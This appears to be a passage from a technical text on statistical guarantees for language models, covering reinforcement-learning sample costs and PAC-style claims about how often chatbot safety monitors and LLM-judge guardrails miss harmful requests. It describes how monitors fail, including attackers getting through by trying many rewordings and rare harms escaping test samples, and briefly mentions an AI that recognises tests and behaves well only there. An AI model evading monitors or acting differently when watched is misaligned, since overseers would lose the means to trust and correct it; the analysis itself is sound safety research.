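Reinforcement learning on a language model often resembles the 30-reply problem. The actions are tokens, and a checker may give a reward only if the final answer is correct. With ten plausible tokens at each of 20 positions, there are 10²⁰ possible responses. Training is feasible because the base model (the model before this training) already gives some good responses a reasonable probability.

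*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separates the number of rewards a learner needs from the number of responses it must generate. It studies models in which training adjusts only a final layer and a penalty keeps the model close to the base model. Active exploration can keep the number of rewards small even if the base model almost never produces a good response. But the number of generated responses, and so the running time, is at least on the order of the coverage coefficient, unless the penalty is strong enough to limit that coefficient. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the target model raises the probability of any response relative to the base model. If a good response must become a million times as likely, the learner must generate at least on the order of a million responses.

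Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse a more common method, which makes rewarded responses more likely. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, order 1/α + 1/ε rewards are enough to raise this probability to 1 − ε, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the margin. For a response of 20 tokens with ten options each, 1/α is 10²⁰ if the base model does no better than choosing at random. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth with length when rewards depend only on the final answer. A checker that judges the response after each token makes the problem easier, as visible progress did in the chain of 30 replies, because the number of rewards needed then grows in proportion to the length. In the 20-token example, this suggests a number in the hundreds, ignoring the same factors.

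What a learner can achieve also depends on its access to the generator. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) finds that, for learners that must write every response from the beginning, the decisive limit is what the current model can reach by itself. This does not hold for all learners, since some can restart from a partial response.

Experiments agree with the basic prediction. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used ordinary training to make a target response more or less likely, then rewarded the model only for complete success. Models that gave the target too little probability at the start learned nothing. When the task required a whole chain of reasoning, a model that had already seen the correct derivation reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

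It is less clear whether such training can create abilities the base model lacks. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes evidence that training mainly makes rare successes reliable. Trained models do better when given only a few attempts, but base models often catch up when given many. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work on both sides of this question. According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), there is ample evidence that current methods can fail without coverage, but the minimal conditions for success are unknown.

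## Writing a safety claim in the same form

A company that runs a chatbot may want to claim that its safeguards rarely let a harmful request through. It can't try every possible request, it doesn't know which ones people will send, and nobody can work out from a neural network's weights how it will respond to all of them. The company can still make a PAC statement from a finite sample, whatever the distribution of requests and however the system works inside. The statement includes an upper bound, δ, on the probability that it is false. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) stresses the same advantages in its method for calibrating neural networks. A regulator can also add up the δs of several claims, so among 20 claims with δ = 0.05 each, at most one is false on average.

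Most such claims concern a fixed, trained network and use fresh examples only to test it or to choose among a few settings. The network's VC dimension then doesn't matter, so testing a model with a trillion weights takes no more examples than testing the mail filter.

### The six items

Suppose engineers have 1,000 candidate monitors, programs that read the requests sent to a chatbot and flag harmful ones. They want to claim, with 95% confidence, that the monitor they choose misses at most 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. Anyone judging the claim needs six pieces of information:

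1. *The harmful event, written as a bounded loss.* Here the loss is 1 if the monitor passes a harmful request and 0 if it flags it. Without a definition, the number may describe a different mistake. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated monitors to limit false alarms. On one set of conversations, false alarms stayed within the limit, but the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. (A loss with no maximum needs a further assumption, as explained earlier.)
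2. *The distribution.* The average here is over harmful requests. If harmful requests are rare, a monitor that never flags anything could meet the same limit on all traffic, like the mail filter that flagged nothing. Claims in *Lumos* (2025) therefore name the distribution, for example prompts designed to elicit harm, on which at least 99% of responses must be safe.
3. *How the engineers drew the sample.* Rewordings of one request can be as uninformative as the duplicate messages described earlier. With 100 requests and 99 rewordings of each, a perfect score may support a limit of only about 10%, not 0.1%.
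4. *The options they chose from.* For one monitor fixed in advance, 2,995 harmful requests with no misses are enough. But if 1,000 monitors each miss just over 1 in 1,000, about 50 of them will get a perfect score on such a sample by luck. A reader who hears only about the winner can't detect this.
5. *The accuracy parameter ε.* Being "95% confident that the monitor is safe" has no definite meaning. With ε = 0.001, a company that receives 50,000 harmful requests a day can calculate that up to 50 a day will get through on average.
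6. *The confidence parameter δ.* Without it, the claim may only limit the average over possible samples. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate monitors in both ways. An average miss rate of 0.1% is compatible with one sample in ten leading to a monitor that misses 1%.

### Between 9,900 and 21 million requests

If the chosen monitor misses nothing in the sample, the finite-class formula for the realizable setting gives (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/0.001, or about 9,900 harmful requests. If it may miss some, the agnostic formula gives 2·ln(40,000)/0.001², or about 21 million.

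The agnostic guarantee only ensures that the chosen monitor's miss rate is within 1 in 1,000 of the best candidate's, which may be too high. But with a sample of 21 million requests, every candidate's observed miss rate is within 1 in 2,000 of its true rate. The claim therefore holds if the chosen monitor's observed miss rate is at most 1 in 2,000.

The engineers can reach the same conclusion with far fewer requests by calculating the binomial probabilities exactly. A monitor with a miss rate above ε misses at most k of n requests with probability at most

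Σ C(n, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to k

By the union bound, the claim is valid if 1,000 times this sum is at most 0.05. The engineers have to fix n and k before they look at the results.

| Method | Misses allowed | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor fixed in advance, exact | 0 | 2,995 |
| Best of 1,000, exact | 0 | 9,900 |
| Best of 1,000, exact | 10 | 28,800 |
| Best of 1,000, exact | 27 | 54,000 |
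| Best of 1,000, general agnostic bound | 10,600 | 21 million |

The last two rows allow the same observed miss rate, 1 in 2,000. The agnostic bound requires nearly 400 times as many requests because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the low variance of rare misses.

A monitor has to be much better than the claim requires to pass reliably. One that misses 1 in 10,000 harmful requests has only a 37% chance of catching all 9,900 in the test. Collecting that many harmful requests may be even harder. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, the engineers have to label about 99 million random requests to find 9,900. An existing filter could find them faster, but the sample would then leave out the harmful requests that the filter misses.

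### Choosing a cutoff or a setting

*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) applies the PAC form to classifiers that return a set of possible labels. The set contains every label whose estimated probability is above a cutoff, and an error is a set that omits the correct label. The cutoff is the highest one that gives at most k errors on the sample.

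No union bound is needed, although there are infinitely many cutoffs, because raising the cutoff only removes labels and so can only add errors. If a cutoff's true error rate is exactly ε, the engineers can end up with a higher cutoff only if this one also made at most k errors on the sample. The binomial formula for a single rule gives the probability that it did. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, 299 examples without an error are enough. The general VC bound that Park and colleagues use for comparison would require about 182,000, even though the VC dimension here is only 1.

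*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to any loss that can't rise as the prediction set grows, so the loss can reflect how severe an error is. In the paper's example of a medical scan, leaving a stroke off the list of possible diagnoses has a loss of 100, and leaving off a normal result has a loss of 0.1.

*Learn then Test* removes the condition that the risk must move in one direction. For each setting, the engineers test the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit, and they keep the settings for which they can reject it. They can divide δ equally among the settings, as in the monitor example, or they can rank the settings before seeing the data, test each one in order at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. With a ranking, they accept a bad setting only if the first bad one passes, which has probability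 at most δ. A monitor among 1,000 ranked ones could then pass with up to six misses on 12,000 harmful requests, compared with 27 on 54,000 when δ is divided equally. But if the monitor at the top of the ranking fails, the engineers can't certify any of the others.

### Guardrails for language models

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) made a claim much like the one about the monitor. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model whose instructions tell it to block or allow a text. They generated 20 versions of the instructions from training data and tested them all on separate data, dividing δ = 0.10 equally among them. Of the versions that met the limit on missed attacks, they kept the one that allowed the most harmless texts.

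One dataset contained 903 attacks hidden in documents for this test. By the binomial formula, a version could miss at most 67 of them (7.4%) if the results were to support a 10% limit on the miss rate. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the selected version missed 6% of attacks in further test data, compared with 60% for the original instructions. It allowed 84% of harmless documents. A smaller dataset had 149 attacks, so a version could miss at most five, and none of the 20 versions qualified. Across two datasets, two judges and three limits, the method found no acceptable version in four of 12 cases.

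A second method rewrites the instructions in response to earlier test results. This would normally invalidate the test, so the search uses only restricted and rounded results from the test data. The method found an acceptable version in all 12 cases. Jawad and colleagues also repeated it on 50 random splits of one dataset, with a 20% limit on the miss rate. It certified a version on 49 splits, and all 49 versions stayed under the limit on the test data, with an average miss rate of 9%.

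*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds a safety judge's error rate without setting test data aside. The method trains only a tiny adjustment to an existing safety model. The bound gives adjustments with shorter descriptions a larger share of δ, like the unequal shares in the earlier union bound. For an 8-billion-weight version of the safety model Llama Guard, using one scaling factor for all layers reduced the smallest description from 576 bits to 80. By the paper's formula with δ = 0.05, this lowers the guaranteed maximum error rate from 21% to 14% for a judge that errs on 10% of 10,000 training examples. The guarantee covers all errors together, so the judge could still miss most harmful outputs if they are rare. It also assumes that the monitored model, its settings and the prompts it receives stay the same.

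Other work on language models uses the same calculations. *C-SafeGen* (2026) divides δ among configurations to derive an upper bound on the risk of unsafe text. A lower bound can show that a system is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025) reports with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test are risky.

### Rare harms, persistent attackers and changing conditions

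Lamb and colleagues regard their results as a practical route to certified oversight of AI systems by other AI systems. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) defends ordinary safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur, who works at a security company, concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to assess common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones, which require other evidence.

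As with small groups of mail, the monitor claim can be true even if the monitor misses every harmful request of a rare kind. If 1 in 10,000 harmful requests asks for help with a biological weapon, a sample of 9,900 harmful requests has a 37% chance of containing none. The engineers could make a separate claim about such requests, but they would have to sample about 99 million harmful requests at random to get 9,900 of them. They could write the test requests themselves, but the claim would then cover only requests like the ones they wrote. Assigning a loss of 1,000 to each missed biological-weapon request doesn't solve the problem, because the sample still contains almost no evidence about such requests.

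Attackers also don't send random requests. If each rewording of a request has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the monitor, someone who tries 1,000 rewordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Jawad and colleagues tested this with 30 attacks and up to 100 variants of each. Instructions from one ordinary optimizer let through at least one variant of 80% of the attacks. Instructions from their second method, with a limit of 10%, did so for at most 7%, or two attacks out of 30. By the binomial formula, that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. The second method's instructions also blocked 42% of harmless documents. Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

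Engineers can make the claim account for persistent attackers by treating a series of attempts as one example, with a loss of 1 if any attempt succeeds. The result then applies to attackers like those they sampled, but future attackers may be more skilled and can learn from one another's successes.

Ordinary changes in use can be just as damaging. By the earlier inequality for distribution change, if 3% of harmful requests are of a new kind, a miss rate of 0.1% can rise to about 3.1%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test of five models that answer only when their stated confidence is high enough. The confidence thresholds were set on one question-answering task to limit the error rate to 20%, but all five models exceeded that limit on another task, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Companies can watch for such changes,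 but detecting one doesn't restore the guarantee. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), reweighting often failed to correct for a detected change.

### Replacing the sample with a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, see these as reasons not to rely on tests alone for the most dangerous systems. They add that a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well only there. Even without deception, people can conclude too much from test results. In one example, they conclude that a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one, and 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles.

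Their alternative still ends in a quantitative statement, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm, but a sample no longer has to represent all future conditions. A safety specification defines the harmful event, and a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves or bounds how likely the system is to violate the specification in that model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9.

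The bound is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%. Some critics think the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit.
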